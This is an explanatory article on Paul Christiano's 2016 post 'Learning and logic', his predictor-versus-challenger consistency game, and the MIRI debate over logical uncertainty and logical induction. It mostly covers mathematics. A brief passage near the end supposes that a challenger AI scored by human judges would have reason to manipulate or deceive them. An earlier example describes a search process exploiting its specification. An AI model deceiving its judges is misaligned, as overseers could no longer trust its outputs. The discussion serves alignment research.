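# Paul Christiano's "Learning and logic" and the dispute with MIRI over reasoning under logical uncertainty

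## Logical uncertainty and MIRI's research before 2016

In "Learning and logic", a blog post from about 2016, the American AI safety researcher Paul Christiano asks how a trained computer system could give sensible probabilities to logical statements whose truth nobody can check. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, was then working on the same problem using mathematical logic, and the post was part of a long exchange between Christiano and MIRI.

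Christiano knew MIRI's work firsthand. He was a doctoral student at UC Berkeley who had written a paper on logic and probability with MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2013, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) lists him as one of its research associates. He later led alignment work at OpenAI and AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute, and he now heads the Alignment Research Center, as Patel notes in *Paul Christiano* (2026). He joined OpenAI's nonprofit board in September 2026 and explained why in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026).

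### A digit nobody has computed

Nobody has the computing power to find the 10^100th decimal digit of pi in a reasonable time. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, suggests that anyone asked what it is will give each of the ten possible digits a probability of about 1/10. That answer seems right, though strange, because the digit is not random and follows from the definition of pi, which the person already knows.

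Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that one has not worked out, even though they follow from what one already knows. For example, one can find an unknown digit of pi just by thinking or computing, whereas finding out how a coin landed out of sight requires looking at it.

Mathematicians handle this sort of uncertainty all the time. Yuan's example is a very large number N that nobody has yet tested for divisors. N is either prime or not, but a reasonable first guess at the probability that it is prime is 1/ln N, or roughly 1 in 230 for a number of about a hundred digits. In 2015 there was no account of what makes a guess like this a good one.

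### Why ordinary probability theory does not fit

Write P(φ) for the probability that a reasoner gives to a sentence φ. Yuan calls an assignment of probabilities coherent if it meets three conditions:

- P(⊤) = 1, where ⊤ is a sentence that is trivially true.
- If φ and ψ are logically equivalent, then P(φ) = P(ψ).
- P(φ) = P(φ and ψ) + P(φ and not ψ), so that the probability of φ divides between the cases where ψ holds and the cases where it fails.

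The logician Haim Gaifman showed in 1964 that a coherent assignment of probabilities to sentences is one that fits a probability distribution over the logically possible cases, meaning all the complete and consistent ways of labeling sentences true or false.

Suppose a coherent reasoner gives the usual axioms of arithmetic probability 1, and the distant digit of pi is in fact a 7. A proof of this exists, even if nobody ever writes it down, because a full record of the computation is itself a proof. Given the axioms, the sentence "the digit is a 7" is therefore equivalent to ⊤, and by the second condition it must have the same probability as ⊤, which is 1. Setting φ = ⊤ in the third condition gives P(ψ) + P(not ψ) = 1, so "the digit is a 3", whose negation is provable, must have probability 0. The reasoner cannot give either sentence probability 1/10. The argument doesn't depend on the length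 of the proof, so it applies to every provable sentence. A coherent reasoner must therefore know every logical consequence of its beliefs, a condition that philosophers call logical omniscience and that no real reasoner meets.

Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) reach the same conclusion in *Logical Induction*. If A implies B, probability theory requires P(A) to be no greater than P(B). Every arithmetical truth follows from 1 + 1 = 2, so a perfect Bayesian must be at least as sure of a true claim about the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2. Garrabrant and colleagues trace recognition of the problem back at least to the statistician I. J. Good in 1950.

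A coherent reasoner can be unsure only of sentences that its axioms neither prove nor refute. *Inductive Coherence* (Garrabrant, Fallenstein et al., 2016) describes a coherent distribution as the state of knowledge one might reach after thinking forever. No computer program can produce such a distribution. It is also useless for reasoning under logical uncertainty, because it already assigns probability 1 to the correct output of any program that eventually stops.

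The classic argument for coherence, due to Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti, is that someone with incoherent probabilities is open to a Dutch book, a set of bets at their own stated odds that loses them money whatever turns out to be true. *Logical Induction* cites a reply that the philosopher Ellery Eells made in 1990: to run such a Dutch book, a bookmaker only has to know one logical fact that the other party does not. The betting argument therefore counts against ordinary ignorance of mathematics as well as real confusion. For example, a bookmaker who had computed the digit and found a 7 could pay ten cents for a ticket that pays a dollar if the digit is a 7, and be certain of a profit, but the seller's probability of 1/10 would not have been foolish.

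Giving up every constraint is no better, because a reasoner could then be fully confident both that a program will output 0 and that it will output 1. A theory of logical uncertainty has to forbid that while allowing the 1/10, and it was not obvious which constraints to keep.

### Why MIRI wanted a theory

Philosophers had treated logical uncertainty as a puzzle about rationality, but MIRI treated it as a problem in AI safety. Soares and Fallenstein gave the institute's reasons in a 2014 research agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*. The agenda also gave MIRI's programme its usual name, agent foundations, which refers to the mathematical theory of ideal reasoning and decision-making.

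Soares and Fallenstein worry that a system much more intelligent than people could do catastrophic damage if it behaved in ways its makers had not intended. They argue that tests cannot rule this out, because a clever search finds solutions that no tester had in mind. They cite a 2002 experiment in which an evolutionary algorithm, used to make an oscillator, turned the tracks of its circuit board into a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Confidence in a smarter-than-human system would therefore require, besides testing, an exact statement of the problem it is to solve and an understanding of why this particular system can be expected to solve it. That understanding has to wait until such systems exist, but they thought that how to state the problem was a theoretical question researchers could study immediately.

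MIRI wanted a description of ideal reasoning in general, comparable to the one Claude Shannon gave for chess in 1950. Shannon described ideal play as a search through the tree of possible moves. Nobody can build the whole tree, but without the idea of it, it would be hard to explain why a practical shortcut should work.

Nearly everything an intelligent agent thinks about involves logical uncertainty. An agent that considers the consequences of a plan, or the effect of running a piece of software, is working out what follows from things it already knows, and it will have to stop before it has finished. If this part of its reasoning is unreliable, the agent is unreliable too. Yet the standard tools for studying reasoners, including probability theory and game theory, assume logical omniscience. MIRI's *New report* on Soares and Fallenstein's 2015 paper "Questions of reasoning under logical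 uncertainty" likewise states that most practical reasoning involves some logical uncertainty, that no satisfactory theory of it exists, and that building highly reliable artificial reasoners requires a better one.

In the case that matters to them, Soares and Fallenstein reject the idea of letting a machine learn how to weigh logical claims, as it might learn to see or to translate. They write that someone with Bayesian theory might safely ask an intelligent system for better and better approximations to a Bayesian reasoner. It would be far harder to hand over the task of "finding good ways to revise how confident you are about claims" before anyone understood probability, because nobody would know exactly what they were asking for. Christiano's post bears most directly on this argument.

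Soares and Fallenstein grant that in many fields application has come before theory, and claim only that safety-critical work needs the theory first. Their chess analogy is weaker than it looks, because Shannon knew what winning at chess was, whereas they admit that for logical uncertainty it was "not yet clear which properties are desirable", or which are even possible. The theory they asked for therefore had to begin by working out which properties to aim for. MIRI also did not intend logic as a blueprint for real machines. Its staff told the funder Open Philanthropy that the systems they had in mind need not resemble theorem provers any more than people do.

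### Attempts up to 2015

Most early proposals relaxed the coherence requirement. In 1967 the philosopher Ian Hacking suggested that a reasoner need only respect an implication once someone has proved it. The reasoner then doesn't have to be omniscient, but as *Logical Induction* notes, this leaves open what the probabilities should be before a proof is found, which is when they are needed.

Later writers looked for a computable process that would start with rough probabilities and refine them toward a coherent distribution. In 2013, Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a distribution with attractive properties, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no algorithm can approximate it. Demski's own 2012 scheme is computable, and its probabilities converge over time to a coherent distribution. *Inductive Coherence* objects that such a scheme may give a theorem any probability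 until it finds a proof, and then jump to 1. If the theorem is about a program's output, the scheme may offer no useful estimate until it has run the program, when the estimate is no longer needed.

Soares and Fallenstein describe a related idea, in which a limited reasoner spreads its belief over "impossible possibilities", assignments of truth and falsehood that look consistent so far, and discards each one when it finds a contradiction. An undated forum post, *Is logic epistemically appropriate?*, describes a problem with treating proofs as ordinary evidence in this way. Whoever chooses which theorems to prove, and in what order, can manipulate the reasoner's probabilities at will. The post considers giving up logic as a way of representing beliefs but leans against doing so.

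Christiano made two contributions of his own before 2016. The first was about self-reference. Alfred Tarski had proved in the 1930s that a sufficiently expressive language cannot contain its own truth predicate, since it could then state the liar's paradox ("this sentence is false"). Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász asked what happens if probability takes the place of truth. Their central principle is that whenever the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, the system is certain that it does:

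a < P(φ) < b implies P(a < P("φ") < b) = 1.

The sentence "this sentence has probability below 30%" must have a probability of exactly 30%. If its probability were below 30%, the system would be certain of that, and hence of the sentence, so the probability would be 1. If it were above 30%, the same reasoning would make it 0. The principle permits exactly 30% because the system can know its own probability to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. The result mattered to MIRI because an AI that builds or becomes a successor has to reason about reasoning like its own. It did not help with logical uncertainty, because the proof shows that suitable probabilities exist without showing how to compute them, and because those probabilities are coherent, which makes a reasoner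 who holds them logically omniscient.

Christiano addressed omniscience itself in his 2014 report "Non-omniscience, probabilistic inference, and metamathematics". According to the abstract in MIRI's announcement, he proposed a tractable algorithm that assigns probabilities to logical sentences and updates them on observations. He saw the main difficulty as relaxing logical consistency enough for a limited reasoner without losing useful inferences. He also treated mathematical theories as hidden structure behind physical observations, so that those observations can count as evidence about abstract mathematics. Soares and Fallenstein judged that neither his proposal nor Demski's "seems fully satisfactory". *Logical Induction* gives a more specific criticism, grouping Christiano's report with Hacking's work. It says the report requires probabilities to respect an implication only after it has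 been proved, and gives too little guidance before then.

MIRI next concentrated on that time. In *Asymptotic Logical Uncertainty and the Benford Test* (2016, first circulated in 2015), Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues consider the number 3↑↑↑3, a tower of threes more than seven trillion levels high. Its first digit will probably never be known. But it is a power of 3, and the first digits of powers of 3 follow Benford's law, under which the first digit is 1 with frequency log₁₀ 2, or about 30.1%. So 30.1% is the sensible probability that this number begins with a 1. Their algorithm estimates such probabilities by looking for a simple class of sentences that includes the one in question, counting how often the sentences it has had time to settle were true, and checking that no subclass behaves differently. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and it isn't designed to satisfy the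 laws of probability, even in the long run.

*Inductive Coherence*, from early 2016, has the opposite strength. Its method's guesses must eventually reflect logical relations, for instance that two claims about a program exclude each other, well before the method can prove either claim. According to MIRI's *New papers dividing logical uncertainty into two subproblems*, the institute had found ways to make good statistical guesses and ways to respect logical relations, but had trouble doing both at once. MIRI addressed this problem with logical induction that September.

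### What a learning system needs

Machine learning takes a different approach. In supervised learning, programmers collect examples with the right answers, such as photographs labeled with the names of the animals in them. The system produces an answer for each example, a formula measures the error, and the training procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers to reduce it. After enough examples, the system often does well on new photographs.

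Reinforcement learning trains a system without giving it the right answers. The system acts and receives a number, called the reward, and training makes the actions that led to high reward more likely. The reward might be a game score, the output of a checking program or a person's rating.

Both methods need a score that someone can observe or compute. So do the idealised theories that MIRI started from. In Soares and Fallenstein's account, Ray Solomonoff's ideal predictor of 1964 is scored on its prediction of the next observation, and Hutter's ideal agent of 2000 maximises a reward defined on what it observes.

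Nobody will ever be able to score a prediction of the 10^100th digit of pi. A system could train on digits that people can compute, learn to give each possible value a probability of 10%, and do the same for the distant digits, which would work perfectly well. It is much less clear that this approach would work for predicting whether a complicated program or plan has some effect that nobody can trace, because training directly rewards good answers only on cases that people can check. In 2016, Christiano suggested scoring the unchecked answers on their consistency with one another.

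## The post of 2016: a predictor trained to survive consistency checks

Christiano published "Learning and logic" by 6 February 2016, the date of MIRI's *February 2016 Newsletter* (2016). The Future of Life Institute's repost of that issue, *MIRI's February 2016 Newsletter* (2016), links to the post among the month's news. The January issue, reproduced in McCaleb and Bensinger's *Why MIRI Matters, and Other MIRI News* (2016), does not mention it, so he probably published it in January or the first days of February. It was one of 41 posts that Christiano describes in *Paul Christiano's AI control blog* as "speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems". "AI control" was his term then for the problem of getting AI systems to do what people want.

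### Goals that nobody can score

In Arbital's copy of *Learning and logic*, Christiano gives the mass of the Higgs boson as an example of something people might want a machine to discover without any outside check on whether it had succeeded. Larger computers and more data tend to improve results on tasks that can be scored, but they help with unscored tasks only if somebody also has a new idea, so unscored tasks fall further behind as machine learning improves. Christiano thinks this matters for safety because people will eventually want machines to do work whose success is not a simple function of anything observable.

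Christiano turns to logic because it is about the simplest case of the problem. A logical formula can state a goal exactly even when nobody can tell whether a given answer meets it. His toy problem uses a program f that is short to write down but far too slow to run. The program takes two inputs and outputs 0 or 1, and the task is to find, for a given x, a y such that f(x, y) = 1. For instance, x might describe a situation and y a plan, and f might be a simulation, too long for any computer to run, that outputs 1 if the plan works.

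This is close to the problem of estimating the probability that f(x, y) = 1, since good estimates would let someone compare candidate plans and choose the best. If f were quick to run, ordinary reinforcement learning would work. The system would propose a y, the computer would run f, and the output would be the reward. For an f that nobody can run, Christiano writes, "I don't know any reasonable algorithm".

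Christiano sets two standards for what would count as reasonable. First, any logical skill that a system shows while earning rewards should also be available for answering logical questions. For example, if a system can learn to earn rewards by making a convincing case for a theorem, the logical reasoner should be able to give that theorem a high probability. Second, if reinforcement learning reaches human level on every task, the system's probabilities for logical sentences should be as accurate as a human's. He admits that both standards are very imprecise, and that it isn't clear what it means for a task to require logic "implicitly". But they are set relative to what the rest of the field can do. He wants a scalable method, which would improve whenever learning algorithms and hardware do, without new hand-made rules.

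A system with a purely logical goal can still learn from evidence about the world. For example, by watching a calculator at work, it can learn that the display is a good guide to arithmetic. Christiano thinks such observations are quite important. He also has a more ambitious reason for choosing logic. He thinks that with enough work, one might write a reasonable stand-in for human preferences as a logical expression. The expression would be hopelessly complex to evaluate, so a way to reason about such expressions would be useful.

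### Two methods he rejects

Christiano says that systems that search for proofs, attach probabilities to sentences, and revise those probabilities by hand-coded rules lag radically behind supervised learning. He blames their use of logic as an internal representation. Someone who learns how X, Y and Z are ordered should place them on a line instead of storing each inequality. For a hundred items, that means keeping one ordered list instead of 4,950 pairwise comparisons. He wants the system to learn which representation and style of inference work best. Hand-coded rules also fail his test of scalability. He writes that the result is at best a race between logical algorithms and the rest of AI.

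The other method treats logic as ordinary supervised learning. The learner guesses whether sampled sentences are true, and people correct it. But people can only correct it on sentences simple enough for them to settle. On hard sentences, they would have to trust a model that had no training on anything similar, and they could not tell if it was going wrong. Christiano finds this kind of transfer from easy cases to hard ones plausible for a simple function like multiplication. But judging logical sentences draws on many abilities, and he would be "completely unsurprised" if many models did well on easy sentences and behaved pathologically on hard ones.

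Training on people's best guesses about the hard sentences would avoid the gap, but the system would then learn to predict those guesses. Christiano accepts that he might someday conclude that AI control has to rest on transfer, but in early 2016 he still hoped to manage without "leaps of faith".

### The game

Christiano's alternative, which he calls "extremely preliminary", trains two systems together. The predictor, P, assigns a probability to each logical sentence. The challenger, A, is a reinforcement learner that is rewarded for finding inconsistencies in P's probabilities. Christiano treats P as a black box, though he suggests a neural network that builds a representation of a formula from its parts. He expects that a working version would need several advances in machine learning.

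The sentences come from a language with variables but no "for all" or "there exists". A sentence with a free variable counts as a claim about every value of that variable. There is also a growing stock of observations, φ₁, φ₂ and so on, which are logical facts that someone has found to be true. A can issue four kinds of challenge:

1. For any sentences φ and ψ, P(φ) should equal P(φ ∧ ψ) + P(φ ∧ ¬ψ), where ∧ means "and" and ¬ means "not".
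2. For any sentence φ with a free variable x, and any term t, P(φ ∧ φ[x:=t]) should equal P(φ). Here φ[x:=t] is φ with t in place of x. A claim about every number already covers the number 7, so adding the case of 7 should change nothing.
3. If φ and ψ are obviously equivalent, P(φ) should equal P(ψ).
4. For any observation φᵢ, P(φᵢ) should be 1.

In each round, A picks a check and the sentences to use in it. A separate copy of P then assigns a probability to each sentence without seeing the other sentences, so P can't adjust one answer to fit the next. If the answers are inconsistent, P receives a penalty and A receives a reward. Training pushes A to maximize the penalty in the current round only, and pushes P to keep its penalty low. The designers might restrict A to short sentences at first.

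For the penalty, Christiano suggests the total Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between P's probabilities and the closest consistent set. KL divergence measures how far apart two probability distributions are, and it is zero only when they agree. If P gives a sentence probability p and the consistent set gives it q, the divergence for that sentence can be written as

q ln(q/p) + (1 − q) ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

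Suppose P(φ) = 0.7, P(φ ∧ ψ) = 0.4 and P(φ ∧ ¬ψ) = 0.2. The two parts add up to 0.6, so P fails the first check by 0.1. The closest consistent numbers are about 0.67, 0.44 and 0.23. The three divergences are roughly 0.003, 0.003 and 0.002, for a penalty of about 0.008 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). The check doesn't show which of the three answers was wrong, so the correction moves each a little.

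KL divergence depends on which distribution comes first, and Christiano does not specify the order. In this example the other order gives almost the same total. For an observed fact, q is 1 and the formula above reduces to −ln p, a standard penalty in supervised learning. The reverse order would make the penalty infinite for any p below 1. With the formula above, the penalty for giving an observed fact a probability of 0.7 would be about 0.36 nats, more than forty times the penalty in the example.

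If A only ever used the fourth check, P could ignore logical structure, and the game would amount to supervised learning on the observations. With the other checks, A can go through a computation one step at a time and force P to give the right answer about its result, even if nobody has observed that result.

### What passing every check would mean

Christiano states that if P violated none of these constraints, it would provably match a probability distribution over models consistent with the observations. "Models" here means the logically possible cases in Gaifman's 1964 result.

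Roughly, the first check divides the probability of a sentence among finer and finer cases, and the second brings in the particular instances that expose a contradiction. The contradictory cases must then get probability 0, which leaves all the probability on cases that could hold. The LessWrong page *Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* includes a short derivation of the zero probability. If q is a contradiction, then q, "q and q" and "q and not q" are all equivalent, so splitting q into the last two gives P(q) = P(q) + P(q), and P(q) must be 0. The fourth check rules out models that conflict with the observations. It also sets the scale, since a P that gave every sentence probability 0 would pass the other three.

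For this to work, negation has to apply to the whole general claim. Let ψ be "x is even", which in this language means that every number is even. If ¬ψ were "x is not even", it would mean that no number is even. Both claims are false of the whole numbers, so a perfectly accurate P would give probability 0 to both parts of a true φ and be penalized despite its accuracy. So ¬ψ must mean that at least one number is not even. Christiano doesn't say this explicitly, and it brings "there exists" back into a language that officially lacks it.

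P can never pass every check, because that would require full coherence and therefore logical omniscience, which no program can achieve. Christiano writes that P "will never converge" to a fully coherent distribution, so the practical question is what P learns while it still fails some checks.

### Relevance

P always has inconsistencies that A can find, so training keeps correcting new ones. Training guarantees only that P becomes consistent on the kinds of questions A tends to generate, and A gets the same reward for a contradiction about something trivial as for an equally large one about the sentence people care about. Christiano calls this the most important deficiency in the scheme and says that without a correction "the whole thing is useless".

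One of Christiano's examples shows how much depends on A. In it, P ignores what sentences mean and tracks only the equations in A's challenges. These equations are linear and together define a region of possible probabilities, and P answers with the region's center. Before any challenge, P gives every sentence a probability of 1/2. If A then asks it to split φ by ψ, the center moves, and P gives φ a probability of 2/3 and each part 1/3. As Christiano notes, P and A together are only doing elementary logical inference here, and all the skill lies in A's choice of what to explore.

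He offers three repairs for a case where people want to know about one sentence φ. The first would reward A for finding P's errors about sentences correlated with φ. A's reward for an error about ψ would be how far P's belief in ψ had to move, multiplied by the mutual information between ψ and φ, which measures how much learning one would reveal about the other. But the mutual information is calculated from P's current beliefs. If P wrongly treats ψ and φ as unrelated, the mutual information is zero and A gets no reward for finding an error about ψ, though that may be where P most needs correcting.

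He also considers training a third function, V, to score relevance. V(φ) would be fixed at 1, other sentences would score highly if they were logically related to a high-scoring sentence, and some general pressure would keep scores down. His crudest suggestion is to reward A for errors in simple sentences, so that P would at least notice arguments that use only simple sentences. But P would then have to notice all such arguments, though the great majority have no bearing on φ. Christiano claims no principled justification for the first two ideas and says the third cannot replace a measure of relevance. He sees no easy solution, so the approach may be "doomed" or may just need a clever idea.

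### A judge that accepts only proofs

Christiano also worries about the rule that decides whether A has won a round. He calls it a "dumb" arbiter because it accepts only a demonstrated inconsistency of one of the four kinds. A and P can both learn methods that go beyond logic, such as rules of thumb that usually work, but A can use these only to guess where an inconsistency might be. If P's beliefs are implausible but not demonstrably inconsistent, A can't win the round.

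Christiano shows that the four checks can catch violations of mathematical induction, although none of them mentions it. Induction is the principle that if a property holds of 0, and holds of n + 1 whenever it holds of n, then it holds of every number. Suppose that P accepts both premises for some property but gives a low probability to the claim that 1,000,000 has it. A can ask about 500,000, see in which half P's confidence drops, and then ask about the middle of that half. Each question halves the range, so after about 20 of them A has found two neighboring numbers about which P's beliefs differ. This is inconsistent, because P accepts that the property passes from each number to the next.

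The inconsistency may be very small. If P's confidence falls evenly from 0.95 to 0.05 over the million cases, its confidence in neighboring cases differs by less than a millionth. Christiano replies that a cleverer strategy can keep the reduction "at-most-linear", which presumably means in proportion to the number of cases. Even so, an error spread over a million cases might earn A only about a millionth of the reward, which is a weak signal to learn from.

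He suspects that induction is a lucky exception. P may lose nothing by denying other axioms, even when it has learned enough to tell that they are true. Statistical judgments are even harder. Suppose P gives probability 0.91 to the claim that the 10^100th digit of pi is a 3, and 0.01 to each of the other nine digits. These probabilities add up to 1, and A has no practical way to show that anything is wrong with them. P could generalize the sensible answer of 1/10 from digits that A can compute, but Christiano hoped to avoid relying on that kind of generalization. The game lets people train P directly on the hard sentences, but only for consistency.

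Christiano lists several possible solutions. Someone might show that the dumb arbiter already puts as much pressure on P as any arbiter could, change the setup to make the arbiter's task easier, or find a richer set of checks that covers any argument A might make. The arbiter might also learn, if it could do so without becoming unreliable. The natural way to do this is to train it on human judgments of consistency, which would also let P answer any question that makes sense to a person.

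A would then have a reason to manipulate or deceive the human judges, a danger that formal logic might have avoided. Christiano doesn't think this has to be fatal, because a weak A and P might help to build a stronger system that people could trust, which could take over one of their roles in the next round. He returned to the idea of machines arguing before a human judge in the 2018 proposal for AI safety via debate. Human judges would also have to weigh partial inconsistencies against one another, which he says "looks quite challenging", whereas in logic a set of claims is either consistent or not.

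He considers the arbiter less clearly a deal-breaker than relevance, but more fundamental, and so perhaps the better problem to attack first.

### Why he put results before theory

Soares and Fallenstein had objected that people could not safely ask a machine for good ways to weigh logical claims until they understood what they were asking for. The four checks partly answer this objection by specifying exactly what P has to satisfy. However, they do not specify which failures matter, so the objection still holds on that point.

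Christiano knew of no earlier work that took a scalable approach to logical reasoning. Most research on probability and logic used logic as the internal representation, and the few attempts to apply machine learning used only sentences with known answers. He thought existing learning methods were still too weak for most people to find the problem worthwhile, though he saw signs of change. He had studied the problem himself "a few years ago", with a different motivation. MIRI had said that his 2014 report approached the subject "from an algorithmic perspective". By 2016 he was mainly interested in whether a method would work well in practice, which he called efficacy, and he gave four reasons for prioritizing this over a "clean" theory of logical uncertainty.

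Christiano doubted that a clean theory existed. Researchers already had what he called a mediocre one, and it was no longer obvious which further theorems they wanted. That seemed to him bad, "though certainly not fatal". He wrote this seven months before Garrabrant and colleagues posted their theory of logical induction. He thought the practical problem was clear, because symbolic reasoning would need more effective methods to play any part in real AI systems.

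His third reason was that if AI control became a serious issue soon, a scalable method would matter much more than a theory, and trying to build such a method would help settle whether logic had any role in practical AI. Finally, he thought researchers understood what a method needs to be effective but not what a clean theory would require of it. He therefore expected work on effectiveness to improve the theory more than the theory would improve effectiveness. Soares and Fallenstein had proposed the opposite order for safety-critical work.

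## Logical induction and the exchange with MIRI researchers, 2016 to 2019

When Christiano wrote his post, MIRI had no finished theory to compare with it. In Arbital's copy of the post, he writes that even with infinite computing power "we don't have especially good models" of how to solve the problem. MIRI produced such a model in September 2016, and much of the later argument was about whether it would be useful for real systems.

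### Two methods that would not combine

MIRI had already dealt with two parts of the problem separately. *Inductive Coherence* covered logical relations, and a companion paper by Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor covered statistical patterns. In the companion paper, a forecaster sees the results of short computations quickly and has to predict the results of long ones, which may arrive much later.

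These delays can undermine the sensible method of following whichever forecaster has the best record. Suppose results come in ever longer batches, a single coin flip decides every result in a batch, and nobody sees any of them until the batch is over. After a long batch of heads, the method will favor a forecaster that always predicts heads, though the next batch depends on a new flip. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor instead scored forecasters on a sparse selection of independent predictions, so that one flip could not count thousands of times. Their method approaches the best possible predictions, but only if one of the forecasters it consults makes them.

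According to MIRI, neither method helped with the other's problem. Soares (2016) writes in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews* that attempts to combine the two methods' advantages led to logical induction.

### A market in sentences

Logical induction treats a reasoner's probabilities as prices. A share in a sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 50% on day n, anyone may buy or sell shares in φ for 50 cents that day. A theorem prover keeps adding to a list of proved sentences, and the reasoner tries to predict which sentences will be added.

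A trader is a rule that turns each day's prices into orders to buy and sell. It is efficient if a computer can work out its strategy for day n in time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2017), in *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience*, define exploiting the market in terms of the value of a trader's holdings. Each day, the holdings have a value under every way of labeling sentences true or false that fits what the prover has shown so far. The trader exploits the market if these values rise without limit over time but never fall below some fixed loss. The limit on losses excludes traders that keep doubling their stakes. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

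This requirement is weaker than the rule against Dutch books. A bookmaker who has computed a distant digit of pi can still win a bet on it, but no finite number of such wins counts as exploitation. To exploit the reasoner, a trader has to find a mistake that the reasoner keeps making.

If the price of a sentence swung between 40 and 60 cents forever, a trader could keep buying at 40 and selling at 60, so a logical inductor's prices must eventually settle. If the inductor kept pricing pairs of mutually exclusive claims, such as "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1", at 70 and 60 cents, a trader could sell one share of each, collect $1.30 and owe at most $1. The inductor therefore has to learn to keep the total near or below $1, even for programs it has not had time to run.

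Traders also push the reasoner's prices toward statistical frequencies. If the reasoner priced "the nth digit of pi is a 3" at 91 cents for every large n, traders could profit by selling the reasoner shares worth 10 cents on average. At 10 cents, a trader who can't compute the digits quickly has nothing to exploit.

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computable logical inductor exists and that its prices approach a coherent probability distribution. Sentences that the axioms neither prove nor refute keep a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The inductor also learns accurate beliefs about its own probabilities while avoiding the paradoxes of self-reference. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein had not known which properties to ask for. Garrabrant and colleagues list twelve, and report that if a computer can carry out the method and nobody can exploit it in practice, the other ten follow.

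### How the algorithm sets its prices

On day n, the algorithm uses the first n traders from a numbered list of all the efficient traders. It limits each trader's possible losses by scaling back its trades. It then combines their trades into those of a single trading firm, giving each trader half the weight of the one before.

Next, the algorithm looks for prices at which the firm can gain almost nothing. To show that such prices exist, one can define an adjustment that raises the price of everything the firm wants to buy and lowers the price of everything it wants to sell, while keeping all prices between $0 and $1. Because traders' orders must vary continuously with prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that this adjustment leaves some set of prices unchanged. At those prices, the firm buys only shares that already cost $1 and sells only shares that already cost $0, so it can't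 profit whatever turns out to be true.

The algorithm searches until it finds prices close enough to these that the firm can gain at most 1/2ⁿ dollars on day n, and so never more than a dollar in total. If any trader could make unlimited profits with limited losses, the firm would too, because it copies a fraction of that trader's orders. So no trader on the list can exploit the market.

The algorithm is far too slow to use. Trying every combination of prices for just ten sentences, to the nearest cent, would take more than 10^20 attempts. A trader that detects a useful pattern might also be the billionth on the list, and so would not enter until day one billion, with a tiny weight. Garrabrant and colleagues describe their result as a "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical account" of logical uncertainty.

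### The market and the game

Christiano's game also improves probabilities by testing them against an adversary. But the adversary is a single trained system, A, and any mistake that A fails to find can remain in P. The proofs about logical inductors depend on the market eventually including every efficiently computable trader, so they would not apply to a market with only one trained trader.

The two schemes also differ in what counts as a successful attack. A has to show within one round that P's answers break one of four rules, while a trader only has to do better than the market's prices over many bets, as the prover settles them. The market can therefore correct persistently absurd probabilities for digits of pi, which Christiano's "dumb" arbiter had no way to penalize.

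However, the market's guarantee concerns only the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues show that changing a logical inductor's prices on any finite number of days leaves it a logical inductor. Its prices could therefore be nonsense for the first trillion days, and the criterion does not determine its prices for claims about the 10^100th digit on any particular day. Christiano's game guarantees nothing even in the long run, but it penalizes P for the mistakes that A finds now, and it should improve as learning algorithms do.

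Logical induction avoids the relevance problem only because its market has unlimited time. Every efficient trader eventually gets to trade, so the algorithm does not have to choose which mistakes to look for. With limited time it would have to, and Garrabrant and colleagues concede that it does not "think about what to think about". Logical induction weakened Christiano's doubt that a clean theory existed, but it did not help with the relevance problem, which he considered the most serious defect in his own scheme.

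### Do heuristics need a theory behind them?

Before deciding on a grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked twelve anonymous reviewers to assess MIRI's recent papers. Eight were outside experts and four were Open Philanthropy's technical advisers, including Christiano. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) covers *Inductive Coherence*, the paper on delayed results, and a third paper on self-reference in proof systems, but not logical induction.

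One adviser, reviewing the paper on self-reference, expected AI agents to be "heuristic reasoners" that use logic when useful but do not fundamentally work by proving theorems. Another expected that people would have to train systems to reason well and then learn from experience how reliable they were.

Soares agreed that advanced AI systems "will almost certainly not be logic-based", but he argued that heuristics approximating something that wouldn't work probably won't work well either. Self-reference can cause trouble for any system that reasons about itself, whether or not it uses proofs. This is a good reason to want a sound ideal, but it doesn't show that a trained system would approximate an ideal that MIRI had written down.

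The adviser who reviewed *Inductive Coherence* thought that researchers could learn more from a real system such as AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which estimates its chance of winning from each position. If AlphaGo can move to a winning position, it should recognize that its current position is also winning. The adviser expected this kind of consistency to improve with more search and training, and thought it would be easier to prove strong results about it. The adviser also pointed out that a system can miss patterns and still be safe if it is suitably unsure, whereas one that meets MIRI's long-run standard can be certain of things it has not proved. Soares replied that the aim was to fill basic gaps in the understanding of good reasoning, not to achieve perfection.

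An outside reviewer of *Inductive Coherence* objected that working through all possible proofs takes exponential time, and that such a method would probably stall before it gave any reasonable probabilities. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that even a hopelessly slow algorithm was progress because the existing ideals of induction were not computable at all.

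Soares and Christiano described the underlying problem in nearly the same way. Soares imagines a function that takes an AI's next action and returns how good the universe would be if the AI took it. He writes that the whole AI problem is to find an input that makes the output large. In Christiano's toy problem, the task is likewise to find a good input to a function that nobody can run. Soares concluded that researchers need a principled theory of logical uncertainty, while Christiano concluded that they need a scalable learner. Soares thought he differed from the advisers mainly on two questions: how hard it is to align very capable systems without a principled understanding of their reasoning, and whether basic research can change which kind of AI comes first.

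### Testing the disagreement in time

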